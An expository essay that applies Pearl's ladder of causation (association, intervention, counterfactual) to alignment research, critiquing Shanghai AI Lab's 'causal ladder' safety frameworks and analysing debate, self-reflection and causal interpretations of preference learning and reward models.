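# Association, intervention and counterfactual as a roadmap for alignment research

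## What are the three levels, and why can one not answer questions at the next?

The computer scientist Judea Pearl orders questions about cause and effect into three levels, which he calls the causal hierarchy or the ladder of causation. Level 1, association, covers what goes with what, such as how likely a disease is in someone who has a certain symptom. Level 2, intervention, covers what happens if somebody acts, such as whether a headache will go away if the patient takes an aspirin. Level 3, counterfactual, covers what would have happened in a particular past case if something had been different. For example, if a patient took an aspirin and the headache went away, would it have gone away anyway? Evidence from one level is not, in general, enough to answer questions at the level above.

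Alignment research studies how to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and how to check that they do. It often uses reward models, which learn to score responses from comparisons made by people or another AI. Developers then use the scores to train another model. Researchers also often study a neural network's activations, the numbers it computes at an internal layer while it processes an input. To read some property off these activations, they train a small classifier called a probe. Reward models, activations and probes all supply evidence about AI systems, and several researchers have used Pearl's hierarchy to work out what that evidence can support.

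### One model, three kinds of question

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines all three levels from a single mathematical object, the structural causal model. It has four parts: the variables under study; background factors, which the model does not explain; an equation for each variable, which computes its value from its direct causes and from background factors; and a probability distribution over the background factors. That distribution is the model's only source of chance, because the equations determine the variables under study once the background factors have their values.

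Their running example is an invented population of patients, a quarter of whom are naturally resistant to a disease. High blood pressure occurs in 95 per cent of the resistant patients and in nobody else. Doctors give a drug to 90 per cent of patients with high blood pressure and to 10 per cent of the rest. With the drug, resistant patients always survive and the others always die. Without it, 70 per cent of resistant patients and 30 per cent of the others survive.

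A level 1 quantity has the form P(y|x), the probability that Y has the value y in cases where X has the value x. Anyone with the hospital's records could estimate it. If X = 1 means treatment and Y = 1 means survival, then P(Y=1|X=1) is 0.74 and P(Y=1|X=0) is 0.32, so the drug looks very effective.

Level 2 needs new notation, the do-operator. Computing P(y|do(x)) means replacing the equation for X with the constant x and leaving the other equations and the distribution over background factors unchanged. In this example, that means giving everybody the drug regardless of blood pressure, and P(Y=1|do(X=1)) is 0.25. If nobody gets the drug, 40 per cent survive, so on average the drug does harm. The records were misleading because resistance is a confounder, a common cause that makes treatment and survival correlate. It goes with high blood pressure, which prompts doctors to prescribe the drug,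 and it also keeps people alive. A randomised trial carries out the do-operation physically by replacing the doctor's decision with a coin flip, which removes the link between resistance and treatment.

A level 3 quantity, P(y_x|x',y'), involves two versions of events at once. To the right of the bar stands what happened: X was x' and Y was y'. To the left, y_x means that Y would have been y had X been x. Take the patients who went without the drug and died. How many of them would have lived with it? Nobody can bring those patients back and treat them, so there is no experiment that samples the answer directly. With the full model in hand, though, it is a calculation, for which Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, gives three steps:

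1. Abduction: infer the background factors from what happened. Resistant people are 25 per cent of the population but only 2.2 per cent of the untreated patients who died.
2. Action: replace the equation for X with the hypothetical value, here X = 1.
3. Prediction: recompute Y from the changed equations and the updated background factors. With the drug the resistant survive and the rest die, so 2.2 per cent of these patients would have lived.

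Abduction separates a counterfactual from an intervention. A patient picked at random has a 25 per cent chance of surviving if treated, but these particular patients would have had only a 2 per cent chance, because their deaths are evidence about what kind of patients they were. By the same calculation, only 11 per cent of the untreated patients who survived would have survived if treated. The doctors in this population chose rather well, since 44 per cent of all patients live under their prescriptions, more than if everyone or no one were treated.

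Pearl (2018) points out in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* that a model we can use to answer counterfactual questions also lets us answer interventional ones, and a model we can use for interventional questions also lets us answer associational ones, since association is the case where we intervene on nothing. He makes this point while arguing that machine learning works almost entirely at level 1, association.

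### Two pairs of coins

Going up is another matter, and a couple of fair coins are enough to see why.

Let U be the result of a fair coin flip, 0 or 1. In one model, X = U and Y = U, so the coin determines both variables. In a second model, X = U and Y = X, so the coin determines X and X determines Y. In either model, X and Y are both 0 half the time and both 1 the other half, so no number of observations can distinguish the models. Intervening to set X to 1 can distinguish them, because P(Y=1|do(X=1)) is 1/2 in the first model, where Y still follows the coin, and 1 in the second, where Y follows X.

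Two variables can also be uncorrelated when one affects the other. Bareinboim and colleagues give a model with two fair coins, each showing 0 or 1. X is 1 when the coins match. Y equals the first coin, except that Y is also 1 when X is 1, the first coin shows 0 and the second shows 1. Without intervention, this exception never occurs, because X is 0 whenever the coins differ, so X and Y are independent in observed data. Forcing X to 1 allows the exception to occur, which raises the probability that Y = 1 from 1/2 to 3/4.

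Two models built from independent fair coins X and U illustrate the gap between levels 2 and 3. In one model, Y = U. In the other, Y = X xor U, so Y is 1 when exactly one of X and U is 1. In both models, each of the four combinations of X and Y occurs a quarter of the time, setting X to either value leaves Y at fifty-fifty, and setting Y does not affect X. The models therefore produce identical observations of X and Y and identical results in every possible experiment on them.

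In a case where X = 1 and Y = 1, we can ask whether Y would have been 1 had X been 0. If Y = U, then U must have been 1. Changing X to 0 makes no difference, so the probability that Y would have been 1 is 1. If Y = X xor U, then U must have been 0. Changing X to 0 gives Y = 0 xor 0 = 0, so the probability that Y would have been 1 is 0. The two models give opposite answers to this question, even though they make the same predictions about everything an experimenter could measure.

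The problem is easier to see if X is a treatment and Y is survival. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* describes a method, dating back to Alexander Balke and Pearl, of putting all the randomness into a single background factor with four values, which here correspond to four types of patient.

| Type of patient | Without treatment | With treatment | Share if Y = U | Share if Y = X xor U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
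| Safe | lives | lives | 1/2 | 0 |
| Doomed | dies | dies | 1/2 | 0 |
| Helped | dies | lives | 0 | 1/2 |
| Harmed | lives | dies | 0 | 1/2 |

A trial measures the share of people who live with treatment (the safe plus the helped) and the share who live without it (the safe plus the harmed). Here both shares are one half, so the helped and the harmed are equally numerous, but the share of patients in each group, h, can be anywhere from 0 to 1/2. The chance that a treated survivor would have lived untreated is 1 − 2h, so it can be anywhere from 0 to 1. A treatment that does nothing to anybody has the same trial results as one that saves half the patients and kills the other half. In general, randomisation identifies the distribution of outcomes under each treatment separately, but not how the two outcomes are related in the same person (Wu and Wang, 2026, *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's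 Causal Hierarchy*).

The table assumes that each patient has a type that is fixed before treatment, which not everyone accepts. Bareinboim and colleagues acknowledge a sceptical literature on whether level 3 is meaningful at all, citing the statistician Philip Dawid. They hold that anyone who accepts a structural causal model of a domain has thereby accepted all three levels. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) notes that when the true model is unknown, one can usually only derive bounds on a counterfactual probability. In the coin example the bounds are 0 and 1, so they don't narrow the range of possible values.

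### The causal hierarchy theorem

The gaps these toy models illustrate are typical, by the causal hierarchy theorem of Bareinboim and colleagues. The theorem covers all structural causal models without causal loops over a fixed, finite set of variables, each with finitely many values. Relative to a given true model, a higher level collapses to a lower one if every model that agrees with the true one on all lower-level quantities also agrees with it on all higher-level quantities. Unlimited lower-level data would then settle every higher-level question. Bareinboim and colleagues proved that the set of models relative to which any level collapses to a lower one has Lebesgue measure zero.

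Lebesgue measure generalizes length, area and volume. To apply it to models, Bareinboim and colleagues treat two models as the same if they agree on every level 3 quantity, and represent each resulting class as a point in a finite-dimensional space with coordinates between 0 and 1. The models with collapse have zero volume in this space, much as a line has zero area in a square. This is the exact meaning of "almost always" in the claim that a lower level almost always fails to determine the next. A model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over the space has probability zero of being one with collapse.

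Level 2 never collapses to level 1. If the variables in the true model depend on one another, one can build a rival model in which a single background factor drives all of them and none affects any other, as in X = U, Y = U. If they do not depend on one another, one can add a dependence that observation does not reveal, as in the model with the two matching coins. Level 3, however, collapses to level 2 in special cases, such as the model X = U, Y = X. An experimenter who sets X finds that Y always equals X. In the terms of the table, every patient is of the helped type, so the shares are fixed. Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, observe that any fully deterministic model over finitely many variables behaves this way.

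A set of models with zero volume can still matter. Engineers build deterministic machines on purpose, so a result about models drawn at random has no bearing on whether a particular machine is deterministic.

Without collapse, *some* higher-level queries are not functions of lower-level information, as *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) words it, but others may be. The theorem therefore does not settle whether a particular higher-level question can be answered from lower-level information. In another invented example from Bareinboim and colleagues, patients choose between a human doctor and an AI system. Three quarters choose the AI, and 90 per cent of those live. If everybody had to go to the AI, 88.75 per cent would live. The question of how the patients who chose the doctor would have fared with the AI has the form of level 3, since it joins an actual choice to a treatment that contradicts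 it, but it can be answered from these figures by subtraction. Patients who choose the AI contribute 67.5 of the 88.75 percentage points, so the remaining 21.25 must come from the quarter who choose the doctor. This means that 85 per cent of that quarter would have lived with the AI, compared with the 80 per cent who do live under the doctor's care.

Wu and Wang would place a quantity like this at level 2 because it does not depend on how one person's two outcomes are related, but they note that other conventions place it at level 3. The border between the upper levels is therefore partly a matter of convention. Observation and experiment together do not determine the joint pattern of outcomes, which is h in the coin example.

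### What assumptions add

The theorem concerns what data can determine without assumptions, and Bareinboim and colleagues explicitly warn against reading it as proof that causal inference is impossible. An assumption rules out some of the rival models. If all the remaining models agree on a quantity, that quantity is identifiable, meaning that the available data and the stated assumptions together determine it uniquely.

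The usual assumption is a causal graph. It has an arrow from one variable to another if the first appears in the equation for the second, and a dashed two-headed arrow between variables that share background factors. The graph doesn't specify the form of the equations. Most of what it assumes comes from its missing arrows, each of which rules out some influence.

Go back to the drug. Suppose a researcher has only the hospital's records and no way of measuring resistance, but does know the graph, and in particular knows that resistance affects treatment only by way of blood pressure, Z. Then among patients with high blood pressure, the treated and the untreated are alike in resistance, and the same holds among patients without it. The researcher can therefore compare like with like inside each group, and average the results according to each group's share of the whole population:

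P(y|do(x)) = Σ_z P(y|x,z) P(z)

In the records, 23.75 per cent of patients have high blood pressure, and all of those who are treated survive. Of the treated patients with normal blood pressure, 1.64 per cent survive. Weighting these two survival rates by each group's share of the population gives 1 × 0.2375 + 0.0164 × 0.7625 = 0.25, the figure the full model gave for do(X=1). The same calculation for untreated patients gives 0.40. The raw survival rate among treated patients was much higher, at 0.74, because patients with high blood pressure make up 74 per cent of the treated but only 24 per cent of the population.

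Statisticians call this procedure adjustment, and Pearl's back-door criterion gives a condition under which it is valid. None of the adjustment variables may be an effect of X, and together they must block every path between X and Y that has an arrow into X. Here the only such path runs from treatment back through blood pressure to resistance and on to survival. Adjusting for blood pressure blocks this path, so the researcher can correct for the confounder, resistance, without observing it.

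So the level 2 answer came from level 1 data, but it also depended heavily on the graph. If the doctors had also based their decisions on some unrecorded sign of resistance, the formula would have given a wrong number, and no one could have detected the error from the records. Pearl makes the same point about a graph in which Z directly affects both X and Y. That graph has no testable implications, so data on the three variables can neither support nor refute it, and the estimate depends entirely on the assumptions.

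Even a correct causal graph, combined with observational data, is sometimes not enough to determine the effect of an intervention. Bareinboim and colleagues give two models in which X affects Y and an unmeasured background factor affects both. The models have the same graph and observational distribution, but P(Y=1|do(X=1)) is 5/8 in one and 1/4 in the other. Pearl's do-calculus consists of three rules for rewriting expressions that contain the do-operator. In general, an effect is identifiable from a graph and the available data exactly when some sequence of these rules turns it into an expression that can be computed from those data.

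Getting from level 2 to level 3 requires assumptions about how one person's outcomes with and without treatment can combine. The best known is monotonicity, the assumption that the treatment harms nobody. In the coin example, equal numbers of patients are helped and harmed, so if nobody is harmed, nobody is helped either, and every treated survivor would have lived without treatment. Experiments alone do not determine the share of patients helped, and Shpitser and Pearl (2012), in *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested*, give monotonicity as an example of the assumptions needed to identify it. They also characterise completely which counterfactual probabilities researchers can infer from physical experiments, so one can check whether a particular question is answerable.

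A trial can refute monotonicity by showing that fewer patients survive with treatment than without, as would happen in a trial of the blood-pressure drug, but confirming it is much harder. Ibeling and Icard proved that even unlimited data from every conceivable experiment cannot statistically verify an assumption strong enough to justify arbitrary counterfactual conclusions from observational and experimental data. Support for such an assumption has to come from elsewhere, such as knowledge of how the drug acts in the body.

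## Who has proposed the hierarchy as a plan for alignment, and what does it classify?

Pearl's hierarchy sorts questions. In December 2024 four researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory used it to sort safety techniques, and presented the result as a roadmap to trustworthy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across the whole range of cognitive work. Yang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards AI-45° Law*, start from a complaint. There were plenty of safety proposals and plenty of warnings about extreme risks, but no comprehensive guidance on how to balance safety and capability. They respond with a principle and a classification. The principle, the "AI-45° Law", is that safety and capability should grow together, like a diagonal line on a graph with one on each axis. The classification, the "Causal Ladder of Trustworthy AGI", arranges existing research into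 three layers modelled on association, intervention and counterfactual:

- The Approximate Alignment layer contains supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example responses, and unlearning, which trains it to lose particular knowledge or behaviour.
- The Intervenable layer contains learning from feedback, scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise systems whose work they cannot fully check), mechanistic interpretability (the study of a network's internal computations) and adversarial training, which uses attacks on a model as training material.
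- The Reflectable layer contains value reflection, in which a system examines its own conduct and values, world models, which predict how an environment will behave, and counterfactual interpretability, which explains an output by what would have changed it.

Yang and colleagues also define five levels of trustworthiness: perception, reasoning, decision-making, autonomy and collaboration. These levels describe what people would trust a system to do, and nothing in Pearl's hierarchy corresponds to them. Yang and colleagues present the whole scheme in a position paper and leave empirical validation to future work.

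### What the laboratory built next

Seven months later, Shanghai AI Lab's *SafeWork-R1* (2025) presented a model developed under the 45° principle. The developers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model that handles text and images, on examples of step-by-step reasoning. They then put it through three stages of reinforcement learning, with separate verifiers scoring safety, values and knowledge. Its scores improved by an average of 46.54 per cent on safety benchmarks and 13.45 per cent on seven general ones. The developers call the training framework SafeLadder, but its steps are stages of training, not levels of causal question.

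Shanghai AI Lab lists self-reflection among the abilities this training produced, which would put the model on the Reflectable layer, although fine-tuning and reinforcement learning belong to the layers below. Part of the evidence is a measurement of mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The mutual information between the model's internal representations and a reference response jumps at certain words in a response, such as "remember" and "avoid". This supports the claim that the model encodes safety-relevant information at those points. But mutual information depends only on how often values occur together, so it is a level 1 quantity and can't establish that the representations make the response safer. Testing that would require changing the representations and seeing how the response changes.

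*R²AI* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, September 2025), which shares two authors with the original four-author paper, extends the ladder to five steps. It calls the first two Alignment and Intervention, and splits reflection into three. In mimetic reflection, a system imitates safe behaviour, simulates outcomes and reasons about counterfactuals. In evolutionary reflection, its safety mechanisms keep adapting to new threats. In verifiable reflection, it can prove that its safety guarantees hold. Pearl's hierarchy stops at counterfactuals, so it has no equivalent of the last two steps.

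Learning from human feedback also moved from the second layer down to the first, on the grounds that this kind of alignment is static and correlation-based. Steering, which adds a chosen vector to a network's activations to shift its behaviour, went into the first layer even though it acts directly on the network's internals. Mechanistic interpretability stayed in the second because it offers tools for finding unsafe circuits and intervening on them. If the layers followed from Pearl's definitions, anyone could settle these placements by applying the definitions, but I'm not aware of a single reading of them that gives either arrangement.

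Sun and colleagues also offer an inductive proof that a system can stay safe indefinitely. It assumes that the system starts within a defined safety margin, and that any system within the margin can be updated in a way that keeps it there. Every later version is then within the margin too. The logic is sound, but all the difficulty is in showing that the second assumption holds, and neither assumption refers to association, intervention or counterfactuals.

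The laboratory's latest work, *ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), puts something like that update step into practice through repeated rounds of attack and repair. Three automated attack methods find prompts that draw unsafe responses from the current model, and an AI research agent then tries out training recipes based on the successful attacks. An updated model replaces the old one only if attacks succeed less often on held-out requests and its performance in following instructions and answering harmless requests drops by no more than a set tolerance. The mean success rate of X-Teaming, a multi-turn attack method not used in training, fell from 86 to 31 per cent across four models. X-Teaming succeeded in 57 per cent of cases against GPT-5.6-Luna, the most resistant of the four frontier models tested for comparison.

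That is a large gain, but it falls far short of what the proof requires. X-Teaming still succeeded in 17 to 43 per cent of cases, depending on the model. The loop also ended after one to three accepted rounds because no further update passed the test, whereas the proof assumes that a safe update is always available. Zheng and colleagues point out that safety training for one version of a model doesn't necessarily carry over to its successors. And an attack success rate measures how a model behaves, regardless of which layer its training method came from, so it doesn't show which layer the model has reached.

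### Sorting by data, by ability or by claim

Other researchers apply the hierarchy to AI without ranking safety techniques, and they differ in what they classify. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) classifies systems by their training data. It argues that any system trained only on observational data, including nearly all current large language models, is provably restricted to level 1 unless it gets causal knowledge from another source.

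This is right about a model trained on hospital records, but training text also includes reports of randomised trials. Someone who reads that a quarter of the patients assigned a drug by coin flip survived has learned the result of an intervention, although they have only observed a sentence. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* also infers a limit on ability from a limit on data when it concludes that apparent causal reasoning in such systems cannot reflect genuine causal understanding. The causal hierarchy theorem does not limit what a system can work out once it has causal assumptions, and text contains many of them.

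Ganguly, Fazlija and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of the Role of Causality in Developing Trustworthy AI Systems*, assign levels by ability. They place most animals and most machine learning systems at level 1, tool users who plan their actions instead of imitating others at level 2, and those who can imagine worlds that contradict the actual one at level 3. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) calls for shifting attention from observational to interventional accuracy when scoring systems.

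*TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) uses Pearl's hierarchy to classify claims. It proposes a format for recording what an AI system concludes, on what evidence and with what verdict, before the system acts on the conclusion. Each causal claim is labelled with its level in the hierarchy, and the evidence has to meet the standard for that level. The worked example is an argument that schools should fund music lessons to raise maths scores, because pupils who take them score higher. The higher scores are a level 1 claim, which data on pupils can support. The claim that funding lessons would raise scores is level 2, and family income or parental involvement could produce the same pattern even if the lessons had no effect. The recommendation to fund them depends on the level 2 claim and on a view about how schools should spend money. The verdicts are to accept the first claim provisionally if the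 data support it, defer the second until there is something like random assignment, and reject the recommendation as it stands.

### Can debate raise the level of the evidence?

Chang and Chang apply the same idea to debate, in which AI systems argue for and against a claim. Their proposition is that if all the evidence is observational and the claim is at level 2 or 3, no debate can justify a verdict tighter than the bounds that the evidence and the stated assumptions allow, no matter how long it runs or how many participants it has.

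In the hospital example, 29 per cent of patients received the drug, and 21.5 per cent of all patients received it and lived. Suppose two AI systems debate, using only the records, how many patients would live if everybody received the drug. The 21.5 per cent would still live, but the records don't show how the untreated 71 per cent would have fared with the drug. They might all have died or all have lived, so the survival rate could be anywhere from 21.5 to 92.5 per cent. By the same reasoning, between 22.7 and 51.7 per cent would live if nobody received it. Because these ranges overlap, the debaters cannot establish whether the drug helps or harms.

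Debate can still be useful here. One side might suggest that resistance to the disease affects treatment only through blood pressure. If the other side accepts this, adjusting for blood pressure gives an answer of 25 per cent. Chang and Chang allow that debate can make assumptions explicit, and that an assumption the parties grant changes what the evidence supports. But if this assumption is false, the answer is wrong even though both systems agree on it.

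Partly for this reason, Chang and Chang do not accept a conclusion just because the debaters agree on it. Language models trained on overlapping text will often agree whether or not they are right, so their agreement is weak evidence unless it comes with new evidence. Chang and Chang want the two sides to work in separate contexts, a critic that looks for faults, participants that do not start from identical beliefs, and a verdict from an outside standard such as a judge or a formal checker. These are design arguments so far, since Chang and Chang specify a full evaluation of TRACE but leave it to future work.

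The proposition nearly restates what it means for a quantity not to be identifiable, but it does bear on the Shanghai layers. Researchers usually count debate as a form of scalable oversight, which Yang and colleagues put on the Intervenable layer. Debating a fixed body of observational evidence doesn't produce interventional evidence, so producing such evidence can't be the reason debate belongs on that layer. If a debater runs an experiment, it is the experiment that raises the level of the evidence.

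### Is self-review a counterfactual?

Reflection is at the top of both Shanghai schemes, and Ganguly and colleagues list introspection and retrospection among level 3 abilities. Pearl's definition of level 3 is narrower because it requires three steps, abduction, action and prediction. A model need not take any of these steps to reread its answer and spot an arithmetic slip, since it is taking a question and an answer as input and producing a verdict.

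In one of ReSI's training methods, an expert writes a critique of a model's response and then judges whether the response was safe. Training raises the probability of that critique and judgement given the request, the response and a set of safety rules. This probability has the form P(y|x), the basic quantity of level 1. The method may well be good, and Zheng and colleagues cite earlier results in which it made models more robust to unfamiliar attacks. It is also hard to place in the Shanghai layers, because it uses supervised fine-tuning, which belongs to the bottom layer, to teach self-criticism, which belongs to the top one.

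A model's reasoning could include a question that is a counterfactual in Pearl's sense, such as whether the model would have given the same answer if the user had not mentioned their own opinion. Answering correctly means removing the opinion, holding the rest of the run fixed, including the random numbers that helped to pick each word, and working out what the model would then have written. A model might instead produce a plausible reply from general knowledge about how such models behave, without computing the counterfactual. The question is at level 3 in either case.

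*How to Build Marcus's Algebraic Mind* (2026) treats Pearl's hierarchy and introspection as separate ways to go beyond association. Pearl's hierarchy concerns causes in the world, while the paper takes its account of introspection from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. In Minsky's scheme, asking how someone chose which resources to use is reflective, asking whether she made a good decision is self-reflective, and asking whether she lived up to her principles is self-conscious. To answer the first question, a system needs a readable record of its recent thinking, but not a structural causal model. Judging whether a decision was good may involve a counterfactual if the standard is what would have happened under another choice, but not if the standard is a rule.

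World models raise a different problem for the top layer, because a system that predicts what will happen if it takes some action is estimating P(y|do(x)), which is level 2. Much of what Sun and colleagues include in mimetic reflection, such as simulating outcomes and anticipating risks, is also level 2. A world model reaches level 3 only when the system uses it to work out how a particular past episode would have gone otherwise, which planning ahead doesn't require.

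### Is fine-tuning association or intervention?

Supervised fine-tuning can be called associational because of the data it uses. Developers collect requests and approved responses, and train the model to make the approved response more probable given the request. The model learns which responses go with which requests, and collecting the data doesn't require anyone to change something and observe the effect.

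But fine-tuning also changes the network's weights from outside, which makes it an intervention on the network. Zheng and colleagues use it this way in their initial pilot runs, where they train copies of the same model with different recipes, one per run, and compare the attack success rates. The results are level 2 evidence about the effects of the training recipes, subject to the usual worry about how much a single run can show.

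Neither description is wrong, but neither produces the Shanghai layers. If every technique that changes a network counts as interventional, then fine-tuning, unlearning and steering all do, and the bottom layer is empty. If the classification depends on the data instead, adversarial training looks much like ordinary fine-tuning once the attacks have been collected, because the model again learns from a fixed set of requests and responses.

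The name "Intervenable" also suggests that the second layer is about whether people can step in. Sun and colleagues describe their second step as treating safety as a control problem, with systems that monitor outputs and interrupt unsafe behaviour. Allowing people to step in is an important property for an AI system, but it is different from level 2 knowledge. An operator may be able to stop a system without knowing what will happen to the tasks that depend on it, and researchers may know from experiments what a change to a model would do while nobody has the authority or access to make that change in the deployed version.

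### What is being classified, and in which system?

Much of this confusion goes away once it is clear whether a level describes the data a technique uses, a claim about the results, or the reasoning a model can do.

It also matters which causal system the level refers to, because an intervention in one system may not be an intervention in another. For a human judge, the variables include the length and content of a response, the judge's tastes and the rating. For a neural network, they are inputs, weights, activations and outputs. For a deployment environment, they include users, attackers and the effects of the model's behaviour. An AI agent may also have its own model of the world, whose variables are whatever the agent represents.

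The table shows how the level changes for a single technique, which is fine-tuning a model on examples of people refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

| What is classified | Causal system | Example | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Human judge | Requests from ordinary use, with the responses people wrote to them | 1 |
| Data | Human judge | Responses to requests whose wording a developer varied at random | 2 |
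| Claim | Network | Fine-tuning this model makes it refuse more of a fixed set of harmful requests | 2 |
| Claim | Network | The model would have refused this request, which it answered, had it been fine-tuned first | 3 |
| Claim | Deployment environment | Users of fine-tuned models report less harm than users of other models | 1 |
| Claim | Deployment environment | Switching users to the fine-tuned model would reduce harm | 2 |
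| Ability | Agent's model of the world | The fine-tuned model can predict what will happen if a user follows some instructions | 2 |
| Ability | Agent's model of the world | It can work out whether a user who followed them and got hurt would have been hurt anyway | 3 |

The causal hierarchy theorem applies to data and claims about the same system. When a claim is at a higher level than the data, supporting it requires additional assumptions. When the data come from one system and the claim is about another, data at the same level as the claim are not enough to support it. Zheng and colleagues' experiments on recipes show how training affects a network's responses under particular attacks. The effect of training on harm in deployment also depends on how real attackers respond to the new model, which the experiments did not vary.

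A system's abilities are separate from the evidence people have about it. Researchers can run well-controlled experiments on the activations of an image classifier that can't reason about causes. If a model that reasons flawlessly about counterfactuals has been observed only in ordinary use, its developers have level 1 evidence about its safety.

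## Is learning from human preferences only association?

Learning from human feedback was in the Shanghai framework's intervention layer in 2024 and its association layer in 2025. Both placements have some merit, because collecting comparisons, fitting a reward model and training a language model against it don't all raise the same kind of causal question.

### From comparisons to rewards

A judge, usually a paid worker or a user, reads a prompt x and two responses, y and y′, and picks one. Developers assume that each response has a hidden reward r, and that the judge's choice depends on the difference between the two rewards. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns that difference into a probability:

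P(judge picks y over y′) = σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

If the rewards are equal, the probability is one half. It rises to 73 per cent if y's reward is higher by 1, and to 88 per cent if it is higher by 2.

The reward model, r_θ, is usually a language model whose last layer now outputs a single number. Developers adjust its parameters θ to minimise this loss, where y_w is the response that won a comparison and y_l is the one that lost:

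Loss(θ) = −Σ log σ(r_θ(x,y_w) − r_θ(x,y_l))

A comparison adds 0.13 to the loss if the model's reward for the winner is 2 higher than for the loser, and 2.13 if it is 2 lower. The formula uses only differences between rewards, so adding 5 to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change the loss. Developers therefore can't learn from the comparisons how good a response is in absolute terms.

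Minimising this loss is ordinary classification. The network learns the probability of a label given the text the judge saw, which is a level 1 quantity. Whether that probability can also be used to answer a level 2 question depends on how the comparisons were produced.

### When a preference rate is a causal effect

*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) treats preference data like the results of a drug trial. The prompt and the two responses are the treatment, and the judge's label is the outcome. L(x;y,y′) is the label a particular judge would give on seeing prompt x with responses y and y′, with 1 for y and 0 for y′. Each judge has a potential label for every prompt and pair of responses, but the data contain only the labels for those the judge saw.

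The average of L(x;y,y′) over all judges is the share who would pick y if they all saw this pair, or P(L=1|do(x,y,y′)). In Pearl's scheme this average is at level 2, intervention, because it does not condition on what happened in any particular case. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, however, describe questions about potential labels as counterfactual.

Three assumptions are enough to get the average from data:

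- Consistency: the label a judge gives to a pair is that judge's potential label for the pair. This fails if, say, the software sometimes shows a different response from the one it records.
- Unconfoundedness: the prompt and responses a judge sees are independent of how that judge would label them.
- Positivity: every combination of prompt and responses has some chance of coming up.

We want E[L(x;y,y′)], the average potential label over all judges. By unconfoundedness, the judges who saw this pair would label it the same way, on average, as everybody else, so we can average over them alone. Positivity ensures that such judges exist. By consistency, their potential labels for the pair are the labels they gave, so the average is E[L|x,y,y′], the preference rate in the data. Applying the inverse of σ to this rate gives the difference in reward.

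A company that assigns prompts to judges at random has run an experiment, so unconfoundedness holds by design. Unconfoundedness can easily fail when judges write their own prompts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask more specialised questions than other people and are also more likely to prefer detailed answers full of jargon.

Suppose half the judges are experts, and 80 per cent of experts but only 30 per cent of the others prefer a detailed answer to a plain one. If the company assigns a technical question to judges at random, 55 per cent of them pick the detailed answer. If judges write their own questions, and 90 per cent of those who ask that question are experts, 75 per cent pick it. Under Bradley-Terry, the detailed answer scores 0.2 higher than the plain one with random assignment and 1.1 higher when judges write their own questions. Expertise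 is a confounder, as resistance to the disease was in the hospital records.

### Are preference data observational?

Yang and colleagues put learning from feedback on the Intervenable layer because people or other models intervene during training to guide what the language model learns. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* calls preference data observational and argues that a reward model learns a conditional probability, not the effect of do(response) on what people truly prefer. These claims are compatible because developers can use observational data to intervene on a language model.

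Calling the data observational is still too sweeping, because the treatment has several parts. The responses are one part, and a language model normally generates them by random sampling. If the prompt is the model's only information about the judge, then among people who write the same prompt, the responses are independent of their tastes. The 75 per cent in the example is therefore a sound experimental result about the people who ask that question. In symbols, it is P(L=1|x, do(y,y′)), where the prompt is observed and the responses are set.

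That may be all a company needs if its future users ask the same questions as its judges did. The figure becomes misleading when different kinds of people start asking those questions. For example, if a hospital gives the system to patients, the patients may ask the same technical question but want the plain answer.

Sampling whole responses at random, however, does not randomise length, tone or accuracy separately, because each response comes with all its features together. The data can show that people prefer one response to another without showing which feature made the difference. A reward model has to learn which features matter in order to score responses that nobody has compared, and the data are only observational about that.

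*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* proposes to fix this with an instrumental variable, meaning something random that shifts the treatment and affects the outcome only through it. Its example is a randomly assigned response template that constrains format independently of content. The effect of response quality on preference would then be the covariance of the template with preference, divided by the covariance of the template with quality. But judges may well react to format directly. If they do, the template affects their preferences other than through quality, and the estimate is wrong. Random templates are better suited to measuring how much judges care about format.

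### When two qualities go together

Positivity is unrealistic for whole texts, since almost all possible responses will never appear. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore apply it to features instead, assuming that a limited set of hidden features determines the reward and that every combination of them has some chance of appearing. A reward model can then score a new response using judgments of other responses with the same features. However, some combinations are rare. For instance, complete answers are seldom brief, so there are few examples from which to learn how much judges value each quality separately.

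They tested how much this matters on UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which each response has scores from 0 to 5 for several qualities. They invented a judge whose reward was one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following, and used that reward to label pairs of responses. Then they built training sets of 15,000 pairs in which the correlation between the two qualities ranged from 0 to 0.9. They trained the reward models on the texts and labels, but not the scores.

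As the correlation rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy on shifted pairs, where one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better, fell from 64.5 to 57.8 per cent (guessing would score 50). Accuracy on new pairs like those in training fell only from 69.3 to 67.6 per cent, so a developer who tested only on such pairs would hardly notice the problem.

This is because a pair in which one response is both more truthful and better at following instructions gives no information about how the judge weighs the two qualities, since any positive weights lead to the same choice. Only pairs in which the qualities conflict are informative. If the differences in quality follow a normal distribution, the qualities conflict in half of all pairs when the correlation is 0, but in only 14 per cent when it is 0.9. With unlimited data even a small share would be enough, so Kobalczyk and van der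 Schaar call this a statistical problem and not a failure of identifiability. It is still a realistic problem, since the correlation is 0.63 in UltraFeedback as a whole, and accuracy on shifted pairs had already fallen to 59.7 per cent at a correlation of 0.6.

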